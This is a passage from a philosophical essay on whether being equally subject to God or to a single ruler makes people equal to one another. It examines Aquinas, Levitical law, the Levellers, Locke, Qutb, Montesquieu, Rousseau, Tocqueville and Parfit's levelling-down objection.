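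Aquinas also thinks that some people would have ruled others even if no one had sinned. He distinguishes between a master who uses a slave for the master's own benefit and one who directs free people for their own good or the common good. The first kind of rule is painful to the person under it, so it could not have existed without sin. The second kind would have existed, because people who live together need someone to look after what they share, and because it would be a waste if the wisest did not use their wisdom to help others. He gives the example of the angels, who have never sinned and yet rule over one another in ranks.

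The angels are a good counterexample to the argument that people are equal because they share a common superior. All angels are under God, closer to him than people are, and perfectly aware of how far above them he is. Yet they still have ranks among themselves, so being far below the same superior does not make them equal.

Aquinas also considers the argument from exclusive subjection. In a later part of the same work, New Advent's *Question 104. Obedience*, an objector argues that people should obey only God, because only God's will is always right. Aquinas replies that God's will is the first rule, but God has arranged for some human wills to be closer to it than others, and these can serve as a second rule for everyone else. On this view, a servant who obeys his master is indirectly obeying God. In the last article of the same question, another objector argues that a king's children are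 free in his kingdom, so Christians, as children of the king of all kingdoms, must be free everywhere. Aquinas also rejects this argument, holding that faith excuses nobody from obeying princes.

He does limit the duty to obey. If the emperor commands one thing and God another, people must disregard the emperor, and no human being can command another's inner will. In a passage hosted by the online library CCEL, he also argues that because all men are equal by nature, servants need not obey their masters about whether to marry. A century earlier Pope Adrian IV, who appears in Tyrrell's story about the fly, had put this limit into practice by ruling that the marriages of the unfree were valid even if their lords objected, though they still owed their lords the usual services.

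The same outlook lasted into the eighteenth century. American Affairs' *Liberalism and Equality*, a review of several histories of the subject, gives the example of the statesman Edmund Burke. Burke believed in what he called "true moral equality", by which he meant that a hairdresser's good mattered as much as a duke's. Both therefore had a right to good government, but Burke thought hairdressers and people like them would get it only if they were kept out of power.

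Alexis de Tocqueville, looking back on France before the Revolution, doubted that God's indifference to rank made people of high rank behave better, as a defender of this tradition could claim. American Affairs repeats his story of Madame Duchâtelet, who undressed in front of her menservants because she had seen no conclusive proof that valets were men. French priests had taught for centuries that God judged mistress and valet alike. One anecdote can't show that the teaching had no effect, but Tocqueville thought that people divided into fixed ranks generally stopped seeing those in other ranks as their fellows, whatever they professed in church.

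### "Not slaves to slaves"

The second argument begins from the law of ancient Israel. Leviticus 25 deals with Israelites who have become so poor that they sell themselves. In ESV's *Leviticus 25:39–26:9*, God tells the buyer to treat such a man as a hired worker and to free him in the jubilee year, which came every fifty years. God's reason is that the Israelites already belong to him: "they are my servants, whom I brought out of the land of Egypt". The Hebrew word for "servant" also means "slave", so God is saying that the Israelites may not be anyone else's slaves because they are his.

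The rabbis made the reasoning plainer. In Exodus, a Hebrew slave who refuses his freedom after six years has his ear pierced with an awl against a door. Yohanan ben Zakkai, a first-century rabbi, asked why the ear was chosen. In Steinsaltz Center's *Kiddushin Daf 22b*, he answers that this ear heard God say at Mount Sinai that the Israelites were his slaves, which means that they should not be "slaves to slaves", and the man took a human master anyway. In another early version, which Silverstein quotes, the man can't serve both God and a human master, and he has thrown off the yoke of Heaven for a yoke of flesh and blood.

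Roman masters allowed their slaves to have slaves, as in Fortunata's case, but the rabbis took Leviticus to mean that God does not. So the conclusion rests on the terms of God's ownership of people as well as on his owning them.

Those terms do not cover everyone. Immediately after forbidding the Israelites to enslave one another, God permits them to buy slaves from the surrounding nations and from foreigners living among them. These slaves "may be your property", and their owners may leave them to their sons for ever. God's claim to the Israelites in these verses comes from rescuing them from Egypt, as if he had bought them out of slavery, and he hadn't rescued the foreigners. A claim that came simply from his being God would seem to cover foreigners too. So the argument that people who belong to God cannot have human masters protects only those who belong to him in the relevant way.

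The rabbis kept this limit. The page of the Talmud that contains Yohanan's explanation goes on to discuss how to acquire a Canaanite slave, their term for any non-Jewish slave. A buyer could do so with money, with a deed, or by having the slave perform some service for him, such as taking off his shoe. The translation of a related passage at Sefaria explains the words "not slaves of slaves" with "i.e., of other Jews". My Jewish Learning's *Kiddushin 23* points out that permanent servitude for a non-Jew did not offend the rabbis as it did for a Jew.

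Within the group it covered, though, the argument did more for ordinary people than Gregory's. In the passage at Sefaria, the third-century teacher Rav holds that a hired labourer may leave in the middle of the day, and a later rabbi explains why by quoting the verse about God's slaves. The resulting rule, according to Jewish Virtual Library, is that nobody can force a worker to carry out a contract to work. According to Ohr Somayach's *Bava Metzia 9-15*, later law also forbade Jews to commit themselves to an employer for more than three years. Job's servants depended on their master's humility, but this labourer can leave at noon even if his employer is arrogant. He may still need the wages, and the employer doesn't have to take him back.

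But even for Israelites, the rule excluded less than its wording suggests. A man who sold himself just after a jubilee could spend nearly fifty years working for his buyer, who had authority over him but was forbidden to rule him "ruthlessly". In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Slaves 1*, the twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides took the ban on selling Israelites as slaves to be about the manner of sale, which had to be private and respectful, not on an auction block.

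### Levellers and Quakers

For centuries, Christians believed that God ignored rank but did not use their theology to challenge it. In the 1640s, the Levellers began to base political demands on the same texts.

John Lilburne published his statement of natural equality in 1646, while imprisoned by the House of Lords. He wrote that every man and woman since Adam and Eve has been by nature "equal and alike in power, dignity, authority, and majesty" (quoted in Time). In his view, nobody has natural authority over anyone else, and authority is legitimate only by free consent. Bejan thinks the words "dignity" and "majesty" made the statement new. Earlier writers had called people equal only as members of one species, whereas Lilburne claimed that everyone shares the same high rank.

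Lilburne also used the argument from exclusive subjection. He wrote that God gave the first human beings their sovereignty over other creatures "under himself", and that a man who rules others without their consent is trying to take over "the office and sovereignty of God", who alone may rule by his own will. He compared this to the sin of the devils. Gregory had warned rulers that they would offend God by being proud of their power, but Lilburne told them that they offended God by having it unless their subjects had consented.

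The Levellers also put Acts 10:34 to a new use by applying it to lawmakers. Judges had always been supposed to disregard the rank of the people before them, but English law itself gave lords privileges that commoners lacked. A judge could be impartial and still send a lord accused of treason to be tried by other lords and a cobbler to be tried by a jury. Richard Overton, in the passage about cobblers and chimney-sweeps, told Parliament to be no respecter of persons, which means that it too must disregard rank when it makes law. The first *Agreement of the People* (1647), the Levellers' proposed constitution, accordingly demanded that no estate, birth or office should exempt anyone from the ordinary course of law.

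The Levellers did not extend this reasoning to everyone. They treated working men such as cobblers as political equals, but most of their proposals denied the vote to servants and people living on charity, and all of them denied it to women. In a petition of 1649, Leveller women claimed an interest in Christ equal to men's but only "a proportionable share" in the freedoms of the commonwealth.

The Quakers, a religious movement that George Fox began in the north of England around 1650, went further in everyday manners. Lilburne joined them in his last years. Fox wrote that when God sent him into the world, God forbade him "to put off my hat to any, high or low". Quakers also said "thee" and "thou" to everyone, although it was polite to call a social superior "you". At a trial in London in 1670, an officer removed the hats of the Quakers William Penn and William Mead as they came into court.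 The Lord Mayor had the hats put back on, and the court then fined each man forty marks for wearing one.

The Quakers did take off their hats when they prayed, and their theologian Robert Barclay built his case on this in his *Apology* (1676). He argued that people show outwardly that they worship God by kneeling, bowing and baring their heads, so if they do all of that for an earl, they have nothing left to do for God. Barclay cites Peter, who told Cornelius to get up because Peter was only a man himself, and the angel in Revelation who refused John's worship because he was John's fellow servant.

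Gregory had cited both of these stories in his commentary on Job, for nearly the same purpose. Gregory thought they showed that a great man should be uncomfortable when people honour him too much, while Barclay thought they showed that ordinary people should stop doing it. Barclay's readers could therefore act without waiting for a bishop to be modest, by keeping their hats on and accepting the fine.

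Barclay insisted that none of this would level society. Masters would still have servants and princes subjects, and each would owe the other the duties of the relationship. The Quaker argument reserves signs of worship for God, so it removes from human relationships only what counts as worship. A servant who keeps his hat on must still do his master's work. But a servant who has spent his life bowing may mind this less than one might expect, and relational egalitarians who care about social standing would count an end to bowing as progress.

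### Locke's one sovereign master

John Locke gave the argument its best-known form in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who held that God had made Adam king of the world and that later kings had inherited his authority. Locke writes in section 6 that people are the workmanship of one maker and "all the servants of one sovereign master". They are God's property, made to last as long as he pleases, not as long as other people please. Locke concludes that no one is subordinate to anyone else in a way that would authorise one to destroy the other, as though people were made for each other's use.

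God's title here comes from making people, so it covers everyone, whereas in Leviticus it came from rescuing one nation and covered only that nation. If my life is God's, I have no power to end it at will and cannot hand such a power to a ruler. Locke's subjects can therefore give a government only the limited powers they have, whereas Hobbes's could authorise everything their sovereign might do. For the same reason, a man can't sell himself into slavery. Locke says, much as the rabbis might have, that the Israelites who sold themselves did so only into drudgery, since their masters had no power to kill them.

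Section 6, however, rules out fairly little. It forbids people to destroy or use up one another, but it doesn't forbid landlords, employers or dukes. Locke allows elsewhere that age, virtue, birth and merit may properly give some people precedence, and he gives the husband the final say in a marriage as "the abler and the stronger". American Affairs describes him as "largely at peace" with the English hierarchy. He even allowed slavery, arguing that an aggressor captured in a just war has forfeited his life and so may be enslaved. He held shares in the slave-trading Royal African Company and contributed to the constitution of Carolina, which gave every freeman absolute power over his slaves. By Locke's own principles, the children of those slaves were not aggressors, so here at least the fault lies with him and not with the argument.

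Section 4 has a more serious gap. Locke writes there that creatures of the same species should be equal, without subordination, unless "the lord and master of them all" has plainly declared that he wants one set above another. Having a common master therefore doesn't by itself settle whether people are equal, since Filmer believed in the same God. Locke also needs the premise that God has appointed no deputy, and he devotes the *First Treatise* to defending it by arguing that Filmer misread Genesis.

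### Could Locke do without God?

Jeremy Waldron argues in *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002) that Locke's idea of equality is harder to separate from his theology than it looks, though many modern readers would like to keep only the equality.

Locke says in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that people draw the boundaries between species themselves, by deciding which likenesses to count. He therefore cannot simply say that all humans are equal because they are human, and has to identify a particular likeness that matters. Waldron thinks it is the power of abstract thought, which Locke believes almost all adults have in some degree. But they have it in very different degrees, and somebody might ask why a genius and a dullard should be equals just because both have some of it.

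Waldron calls an attribute like this a range property, such as being in Scotland. A village a mile north of the border is in Scotland just as much as Inverness is. That explains how people with unequal minds can equally possess a property, but not why the threshold for possessing it should matter. Waldron answers that even a little abstract thought is enough to work out that there is a God and that one has duties to him. Anyone who can do this is on God's business, and other people must treat them accordingly, however slow they are. Without God, there may still be a threshold between those who can think abstractly and those who can't, but Waldron doubts that we would have a reason to choose that threshold or to ignore the differences above it.

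Secular philosophers have offered other reasons for treating everyone above some minimum as equal. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed the capacity to have a plan of life and a sense of justice as the basis. People need only a certain amount of this capacity to live by shared rules and to complain when others break them. Ian Carter, in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), argues that we should ignore differences above the minimum because respecting people involves declining to measure how capable they are. If a clerk at a polling station began to assess how well each voter could reason, voters would rightly feel insulted, even those who were rated highly. This kind of indifference to people's differences doesn't require a superior, since people practise it towards one another.

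In section 5, Locke himself quotes a secular argument from the theologian Richard Hooker, which even an atheist can use. Hooker reasons that I can hardly expect other people to satisfy my desires unless I am ready to satisfy theirs, since they are of the same nature. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine made another such argument. He held that where no law has put anyone in charge, there is no good reason for one person to dominate rather than another, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims to be in command.

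None of these replies is complete. A clever man may say that his cleverness is a good reason to put him in command, and someone then has to explain why it isn't. The best answer seems to be that even if I could run your life better than you do, that wouldn't give me a right to run it. People readily accept this about their own lives, though a critic can still ask why.

Waldron is probably right that Locke's reasons are theological and can't be made secular just by deleting the word "God". But this doesn't show that theology gives equality a more secure basis. Someone who is unsure why human beings are equal is seldom surer that God made them, that he owns what he makes, and that he has appointed nobody to manage it. Aquinas and Filmer accepted the first two claims but reached the opposite conclusion to Locke's. Locke's threshold also excludes infants and people with severe mental disabilities,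 who cannot reason their way to God. A religious writer can include them by saying that God loves them too, but then equality no longer depends on the capacity for abstract thought.

### Qutb and the people who apply God's law

The most far-reaching modern version of the argument is in *Milestones* (1964) by Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian Islamist who had recently spent about ten years in President Nasser's prisons. Nasser's government hanged him two years later. Qutb argues that in every existing society some people rule over others by making the laws they must live by, a power he believes belongs only to God. He therefore sees Islam as a declaration that human beings are free from servitude to one another because they all submit to God alone.

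Qutb's idea of servitude is much wider than Locke's, and he objects to obedience itself, whereas Barclay objected only to bowing. Qutb retells a tradition in which Muhammad recited a verse accusing Christians of treating their priests as lords. Adi ibn Hatim, a former Christian, objected that they had never worshipped their priests. Muhammad replied that they had let the priests decide what was lawful and what was forbidden, and had obeyed them, and that this was worship. By this standard, a citizen who obeys an ordinary parliament is worshipping its members.

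He anticipates the objection that somebody will have to govern. God's rule, he writes, means that God's law is in force and is the final authority, not that priests or men who claim to speak for God rule. But someone still has to decide what that law requires in each case. Muslim tradition credits Umar, the second caliph, with suspending the penalty for theft, the loss of a hand, during a famine. Hungry thieves were spared because of Umar's judgment as well as God's law, and another caliph might have judged differently.

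Hobbes had seen the same problem. He wrote in *Leviathan* that people sometimes excuse disobedience by claiming a covenant with God, but that such a covenant can only be made through someone who represents God on earth. He concluded that subjects should obey the sovereign, whom he considered God's lieutenant. Qutb would have detested this conclusion, but he has no good way to avoid some kind of lieutenant. He calls for a vanguard of believers to create the new order, and they at least will have to decide who is obstructing it.

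Some Muslims might reply that a law no ruler can change is itself a protection. This is partly true, since a king cannot then rewrite the law of inheritance to favour his cousins, and a scholar who knows the law can tell him so. But this shifts power towards the scholars, and their power may be harder to resist than ordinary political power, because a subject who disputes a ruling on God's law may be accused of disagreeing with God.

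The terms of subjection to God are also unequal. Qutb says that nobody may force people to become Muslims, but he follows a medieval scheme in which non-Muslims under Islamic rule pay a special tax. Like the foreigners in Leviticus, these non-Muslims are under the same God as their neighbours but on different terms.

### Height or exclusion?

God's height above his creatures does not by itself make them equal to one another. Gregory's Rome and Aquinas's angels were both ranked, though God was held to be as far above them as anywhere else. Gregory and Barclay read the same two stories about people who knelt to the wrong being, and they agreed about how far God was above both the kneeler and the one who received the honour. They disagreed about whether God lets human superiors receive any of what is due to him.

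In the cases where something changed, it changed because the common superior ruled out other masters. A labourer could walk off at noon because he already had a master, and Lilburne could call the Lords usurpers because they had taken God's place. A superior can rule out other masters without being better than his subjects. If a farmer hires two men and tells them to take orders only from him, each can ignore the other's orders, even though the farmer is no better than they are.

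God's height above humans does help. The farmer's neighbour might outbid him, or a stronger man might drive him off his land, and the two labourers would then have a new master. Nobody can outbid God or inherit from him, so a claim that he alone may rule doesn't lapse when circumstances change. Nor can anyone claim an exemption as God's near-equal, as a duke might with a king.

But whether a superior excludes other masters depends on what he wants, and people can't infer that from his greatness. Aquinas thought God wanted deputies, and Locke thought he didn't. The rabbis thought God objected to Jews having human masters but not to Canaanites having them. All of them were describing the same relationship between God and human beings, and servants gained or lost depending on the answer.

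## Is equality worth having if everyone is equally powerless?

If a human ruler shut out every other master, as Lilburne and Locke thought God had done, his subjects would have horizontal equality, since none of them could command another. Montesquieu, Rousseau and Tocqueville all described people in roughly this position, and none of them thought it enviable.

### "Because they are nothing"

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), writes that people are equal in republics "because they are everything" and equal under despotism "because they are nothing". The chapter is about court procedure, which helps explain what he means by "nothing". People complain that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and Montesquieu replies that subjects bear this expense and delay in return for their liberty. In Turkey, by his account, a pasha listens briefly to both parties, has whichever one he pleases beaten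 on the soles of the feet, and sends them home. Anyone who insists on justice there is in danger. A sensible man's safety depends on "a kind of annihilation", so he makes sure that the magistrate never hears his name.

So the people who are "nothing" have no legal protection, and their best hope is that the authorities will overlook them. In this least attractive form of equality as indifference, the pasha disregards the differences between the two parties because he doesn't care which of them he beats.

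Montesquieu had never been to Turkey, and he doesn't mention the Ottoman judges who applied Islamic law, so it is safer to treat his Turkey as imaginary. Even there, people are less equal than he claims. Although the sultan may have the pasha strangled, the pasha is his deputy and can have a litigant beaten, and the litigant can't do the same to the pasha.

The monarchies that Montesquieu admired were openly unequal. He reports that for serious crimes, old French law took away a nobleman's honour and his voice in court but punished a peasant's body, on the theory that a peasant had no honour to lose. Yet he counts such monarchies as moderate governments, which hold even the humblest subject's life precious and take nobody's property without a long inquiry. Montesquieu plainly thinks the French peasant, though below his lord, is better off than the Turkish subject, who has no lord.

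Jean-Jacques Rousseau used almost the same words seven years later, at the end of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). He describes inequality as growing in three stages. Law and property divide people into rich and poor, the creation of magistrates divides them into powerful and weak, and finally the magistrates' lawful power becomes arbitrary, which divides people into masters and slaves. Under a despot, everyone else is a slave, so private persons "return to their first equality, because they are nothing". That first equality was the equality of the state of nature, in which Rousseau imagined people living simply and needing each other little. Equality under a despot resembles it only in that force again decides everything. The despot regards his subjects' belongings as his own, so whatever he leaves them is a favour.

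Rousseau calls this condition both the last degree of inequality and a return to equality. These descriptions are consistent because the ruler is as far above the subjects as possible, while the subjects no longer differ in rank from one another.

But Rousseau's own account of how despots gain power makes it doubtful that a despot would abolish ranks. He says a usurper has to share his power with helpers and give them distinction. Ordinary people let themselves be oppressed because they look below them more than above, and "submit to slavery, that they may in turn enslave others". If he is right, a despot who abolished all ranks would give up the easiest way to reward his supporters. Rousseau could answer that the despot's favourites are nothing too, since he can ruin them whenever he likes. That is true, but it doesn't help the people they bully in the meantime.

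### All equal save one

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville distinguishes equality with freedom from equality without it. He first describes an ideal in which everyone has an equal part in government. Nobody could then tyrannise anybody else, so people would be perfectly free because they were entirely equal. He thinks that, short of this ideal, there can be a good deal of equality without freedom. He imagines a country where each man is on a level with everyone else "save one, who is the master of all without distinction". This master picks his agents from among his subjects without favouring any class.

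Tocqueville answers the problem of the pasha with his detail about the agents. Nobody in this country is born to office, and a baker's son has the same chance as anyone else of becoming a prefect. But this equalizes only the chance of becoming an agent, and a baker's son who becomes a prefect has power over bakers. Tocqueville himself says that people cannot become absolutely equal unless they are entirely free, so he would not have called these subjects fully equal.

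He also thinks that this equality is worth something to those who have it, because equality gives everyone small pleasures every day without effort, while freedom demands great effort and gives only a few people great pleasure from time to time. He concludes that democratic peoples want equality in freedom, and if they can't get that, "they still call for equality in slavery". They will put up with poverty and servitude but not with aristocracy. Their wanting equality doesn't prove that it is worth having, but a man who no longer has to step aside for a lord has gained something, even if both now fear the same police.

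Tocqueville doubts that equal subjects will grow close. He says equality places people side by side with nothing to connect them, and a despot wants to keep them apart because people who care about each other might combine against him. A despot readily forgives his subjects for not loving him, so long as they don't love one another. If this is right, a common superior may remove the barriers of rank between people and then discourage them from becoming friends.

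In the last part of the same volume, Tocqueville describes a despotism without cruelty, which he expected to be the real danger for democratic nations. Roman emperors could kill whomever they liked, but their tyranny affected few people and left the details of daily life alone. The new power he imagines would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would look after people's security and pleasures, manage their main concerns and cover society with small, uniform rules. Its rulers would be guardians rather than tyrants. He says it would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but its purpose is to keep them in "perpetual childhood".

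Tocqueville's comparison of the guardian with a parent shows what he objects to. Hardly anyone objects to a parent's power as such. In *Unjust equal relations* (2024), the political theorist Andreas Bengtson points out that a two-year-old with as much say as a parent over meals and bedtimes would do badly. But a good parent's authority shrinks as the child learns to manage alone. Under the guardian, people get no practice in managing alone, so they never learn to do without him, and he can always truthfully say that they still need him.

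Tocqueville thinks elections would help, but only somewhat. Obeying an elected guardian is less degrading because the voter can imagine that he is obeying himself, but he leaves his dependence only long enough to choose his master. Tocqueville adds that people who have given up running their own affairs will not be good at choosing who runs them. If he had to choose, he says, he would be inclined to think freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because small matters come up every day.

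Tocqueville's complaint is weaker against a ruler who provides services that people can decline. People often hand over tiresome business without becoming like children. I may gladly let an accountant do my taxes, but I can dismiss the accountant or learn to do the sums myself. The subjects Tocqueville describes can do neither. His complaint was also a prediction, about a kind of government that he admitted had no earlier example. Many countries have since built large welfare states without obviously producing the "timid and industrious animals" he feared, although most of them also kept the elections, courts and free newspapers that he recommended.

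### Two countries, each with a queen

When Montesquieu and Rousseau call subjects "nothing", they could mean that the subjects are far below the ruler, or that they have few rights, little security and no voice. A comparison in Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) helps to separate these two meanings. People at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, shipwrecked sailors with no captain and no food are in a terrible position even though nobody is above them. Conversely, a subject can be far below a monarch without having much to fear.

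Two hypothetical countries are each ruled by a queen who inherited her throne, makes the laws alone and faces no elections. In both, the subjects have no power over one another. No one is a lord or rich enough to dominate his neighbours.

In the unprotected country, if the queen wants a baker's oven, her soldiers take it, and if he complains, they beat him. In the protected country, nobody can lose property, liberty or life without a public hearing. New jurors, drawn by lot from the whole population, decide each case, so no subject becomes a permanent judge of the others. The queen can't change these rules, her soldiers refuse orders that a jury has forbidden, and anyone may print a complaint against her. If she wants the oven, she has to give reasons and pay for it, and the jury sometimes rules against her.

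The two queens don't have quite the same power, because each right the baker has against his queen limits what she may do to him. But the queen of the protected country still decides on taxes, schools and wars, and remains far above every baker.

Bakers and butchers are almost as equal in one country as in the other, yet nearly everyone would choose to live in the protected one. This shows that Montesquieu isn't really complaining about horizontal equality, since people who are "nothing" can have as much of it as people with solid rights. Parfit makes a similar point about justice. If we treat everyone equally unjustly, he says, there is no comparative injustice, because we haven't treated some people worse than others. But we have still treated everyone unjustly, and the unprotected baker can object to that without any comparison to the butcher.

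Montesquieu's complaint mostly doesn't apply in the protected country, where the baker can be as litigious as he likes and doesn't need the magistrate to forget his name. Neither do Rousseau's complaints that subjects have no law except their master's will and that they hold their property as a favour. Rousseau quotes with approval Pliny's remark to the emperor Trajan that people have a prince to save themselves from having a master, and this queen is fairly close to being a prince in that sense.

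However, the protected baker still has no say in government. He can argue with the queen in print and stop her from robbing him, but if she decides to close every school that teaches Latin, he can only hope she changes her mind. Nobody else has a vote either, which is some consolation because he doesn't have to wonder why his neighbours count for more than he does, but it gives him no say over the schools.

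Tocqueville's complaint still stands almost in full. Every one of the queen's small rules could get through the courts, and she could arrange her subjects' work, savings and holidays very much to their benefit. People who are safe, comfortable and equal may be slow to notice how much they depend on her. A recent article, *Tocqueville on servants servitude and impersonal domination*, attributes to him the view that believing in an illusory equality produces a hidden and degrading dependence. To meet this complaint, the queen would have to leave some decisions to her subjects and make the rest fairly.

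### Levelling down

Parfit's levelling-down objection, a general objection to equality, seems to fit the despot's subjects well. Parfit directs it at the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. If that view is right, removing inequality must be in one way a change for the better, however it comes about. Suppose that half of a population can see and half are blind, and that someone blinds the sighted half. On this view, there is something good about what happened because the inequality has gone, even though it helped none of those who were already blind. Parfit says we may find this impossible to believe.

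Many egalitarians answer that equality is only one of the things they value. They can say that blinding people would be dreadful, all things considered, and still think it would improve matters in one respect. Parfit (2012) was not satisfied by this reply. He argued that we should also reject a theory if it is wrong about which facts make an outcome better, and the critic's point was that nothing about the blinding is good.

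Parfit was discussing how well off people are. At the start of his lecture he sets aside political equality and equality before the law as important but not his subject. He also counts it among the bad effects of inequality that it can "put some people in the power of others". So his objection was not aimed at anyone who wants equality in order to free people from their superiors.

My good eyesight has no effect on yours, but if I lose my power over you, you are no longer under it. Suppose a count has the right to flog his peasants and the king abolishes it. The count is worse off, but the peasants are better off. This is not levelling down in Parfit's sense, because the change is good for somebody. The same is true if the king loses his power over ten thousand subjects. He is worse off, but each of them is free of him. They may lose his protection against each other, as Hobbes would warn,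 but that is a separate loss to weigh against a real gain.

Some parts of a person's standing are different, though. The count may also have had a right to a proper trial before the king could imprison him, which the peasants never had. If the king abolishes that right too, the count becomes as insecure as a peasant, and the peasants gain nothing except perhaps the pleasure of watching him fall. The levelling-down objection therefore applies fully in this case.

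The king might also take over the right to flog instead of abolishing it. If he then flogs the peasants as often as the count did, they have only changed masters. They may even be worse off if the count used to keep the king's tax collectors out of the village.

Rulers can therefore make their subjects equal by taking away their powers over one another, or by taking away the protections that some of them had against the ruler. Montesquieu and Rousseau are right to despise the second kind of equality. But someone who defends equal subjection can reply that he wanted only the first kind, and that the queen of the protected country shows how one can exist without the other.

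*What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill 2008) explains when levelling down could be worthwhile. O'Neill thinks inequality is bad because it harms relations between people. It stigmatises those at the bottom, lets some dominate others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and spoils fellow-feeling. He compares a society in which half the people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 150 with one in which everyone has 99. If the richer society is full of servants and masters and the poorer one is not, O'Neill thinks moving to 99 could be an improvement in one way, and perhaps even on balance, although everyone's overall welfare has fallen. He adds that in nearly every realistic case some people gain something, such as self-respect, which makes the change much less mysterious than blinding the sighted to make everyone equal.

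O'Neill accepts the objection in only one sort of case. Suppose everyone falls to 75, and the two halves of society now take turns oppressing each other. People are equally well off, but there is more domination than before, and he sees nothing good in it.

O'Neill's reasons imply that a despot who abolishes the nobility has done some good, because peasants no longer have lords to dominate or look down on them. But the peasants' servility may shift to the despot, and O'Neill says that the self-respect he has in mind is inconsistent with living under anyone's arbitrary power. Tocqueville would also expect the despot to discourage fellow-feeling. So O'Neill's view doesn't support Montesquieu's "nothing", but it doesn't justify much celebration either. How much good the despot has done depends on how bad the lords were.

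O'Neill also thinks that equal relations could have some value even if they benefited nobody in any respect. This claim seems harder to defend, and an egalitarian who cares about power hardly needs it, because ending one person's power over another nearly always benefits the person who was subject to it.

### Could everyone have high rank?

Hobbes preferred a low but secure equality to a nation of touchy noblemen, whereas Jeremy Waldron describes an equality of high rank. Waldron notes that people once spoke of the dignity of a king or a bishop, which differed by office. He argues that the modern idea of human dignity keeps this connection with rank but gives everyone the "high and equal rank" that only a few used to have. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, he calls this an "upwards equalization of rank", in which every human being can expect something of the respect once shown to the nobility.

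This looks like the opposite of Rousseau's despotism, because everyone becomes a lord instead of a slave. The difficulty is that a high position needs lower ones beneath it. As John Rawls writes in a passage that O'Neill quotes, "in a status system, not everyone can have the highest rank."

Economists and philosophers call goods like this positional. *Priority and Position* explains that the worth of a positional good to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. Going into dinner first is positional, and so is having a servant kneel to you, and a law that gave these privileges to everyone would destroy them. But much of an earl's rank was not positional. He could expect a hearing before he lost his land, and officials had to speak to him politely and could not have him whipped. An earl is no less safe from whipping when a cobbler is safe from it too. Waldron's proposal therefore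 works for the protections and courtesies of rank but not for precedence and command, which is no great loss because those are the parts of nobility that egalitarians object to.

Waldron's picture is also surprisingly compatible with having a ruler. Barons had high rank even though they were below a king. Some of them knelt to him, but he could not treat them as Montesquieu's pasha treated litigants. The subjects of the protected country are in a similar position, except that all of them have the standing of barons and there are no peasants.

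Real barons, however, had more than the king's word to protect them. Tocqueville points out that in aristocratic times, the men who carried out much of the work of government held their power by birth, so the king could not appoint or remove them at will. They were also rich enough to look after themselves and too well known for a king to ruin quietly. The same inequality that put peasants under barons therefore gave the king reason to fear the barons. An equal subject is weak and alone, with no powerful relations to help him if the ruler oppresses him.

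Tocqueville did not want to restore the aristocracy, and thought any attempt to base freedom on aristocratic privilege would fail. He looked for substitutes that equals could share. Citizens could form associations as rich and influential as a great nobleman. Elected officials could be as independent of the government as hereditary ones, and temporary bodies of private citizens could take over some of its work. A free press would let the weakest person appeal to the whole nation, and courts would have to answer even the humblest person's complaint. He even defended tedious legal formalities, much as Montesquieu had, because they slow down the strong and give the weak time to look around.

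All of these substitutes limit the ruler, and if the ruler could abolish them at will, the subjects would have favours instead of rights. The protected queen's subjects have high rank only as long as her soldiers obey the juries. A ruler who needed no soldiers, or whose soldiers obeyed only her, could grant everyone the dignity of an earl and revoke it whenever she liked.

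## Have strong rulers in fact made their subjects more equal?

Many rulers have wanted to weaken the lords who stood between them and their other subjects, though few have wanted their subjects to be equal. When rulers succeeded, the people under those lords sometimes became freer. How much freer depended on who took over the lords' work of collecting taxes and settling quarrels.

### Why kings attacked nobles

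The French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel explained the pattern in *On Power* (1945). A ruler needs money, soldiers and labour, but in most societies lords and employers already have first claim on them. Jouvenel compares the ruler to a creditor who helps his debtor out of an earlier debt so that the debtor can repay him more. If a king stops a baron from taking so much from his villagers, the king can tax them more heavily himself. The villagers have little reason to object, since at worst they exchange one master for another.

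The ruler and the common people therefore share an enemy in the nobility. Jouvenel retells the traditional story of Marino Falier, a fourteenth-century doge, or elected head, of Venice. One nobleman had insulted the doge's wife and received only a trivial punishment. Another had struck a naval hero of common birth, who could get no redress. The sailor proposed to the doge that they destroy the nobility together, which would have given the people equality and the doge absolute power. The plot failed, and Falier was executed.

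French kings worked more slowly and had more success. They staffed the treasury with men of humble birth and placed royal judges between lords and their tenants. Jouvenel thinks they also did some levelling by accident. To attract silver for their wars, they kept raising the price they paid for it and minting more money from the same amount of it, until a pound contained an eighteenth of the silver it had held four centuries earlier. Peasants who owed their lord a fixed sum therefore paid less and less in real terms, and by the time the lords tried to raise the sum, the king's courts were strong enough to stop them. The falling value of money would not have helped peasants who owed a share of the harvest instead.

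A 1974 review at the Mises Institute calls the alliance Jouvenel describes between ruler and people absurd except as rhetoric, since the people supply the loot and the cannon fodder. Jouvenel would probably have agreed about the loot. He reports that the French estates begged the king to restrain the barons' demands and, in the same documents, complained that the king's own demands were growing.

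Jouvenel has a harder time explaining why some strong rulers sided with the nobles. In 1653 Frederick William, the elector of Brandenburg, wanted money for an army. The nobles granted it, and in return he confirmed their power over their peasants, who ended up under both a stronger ruler and stronger lords. Jouvenel says that a state loses its levelling tendency when weak rulers control it, but the elector was not weak, and his army became the basis of Prussian power.

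### Alike but divided

Tocqueville's *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) examines the results of the French kings' work. One chapter is titled "France Was the Country in Which Men Had Become the Most Alike". By the eighteenth century, royal officials governed all the provinces under much the same rules, and most lords no longer governed their villages. Nobles and prosperous commoners had the same education, read the same books and had similar manners.

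In the next chapter, Tocqueville argues that these similar people were more divided than ever. Nobles were exempt from the *taille*, the main direct tax. He traces the exemption to the late Middle Ages, when the nobles let the king tax the people without the people's consent, provided that he did not tax the nobles. Every later increase in the tax made the exemption more valuable. If the tax takes a twentieth of a commoner's income, the nobleman next door is only slightly better off, but if it takes a fifth, the difference is hard to forgive. The king's growing power had therefore widened an inequality among his subjects.

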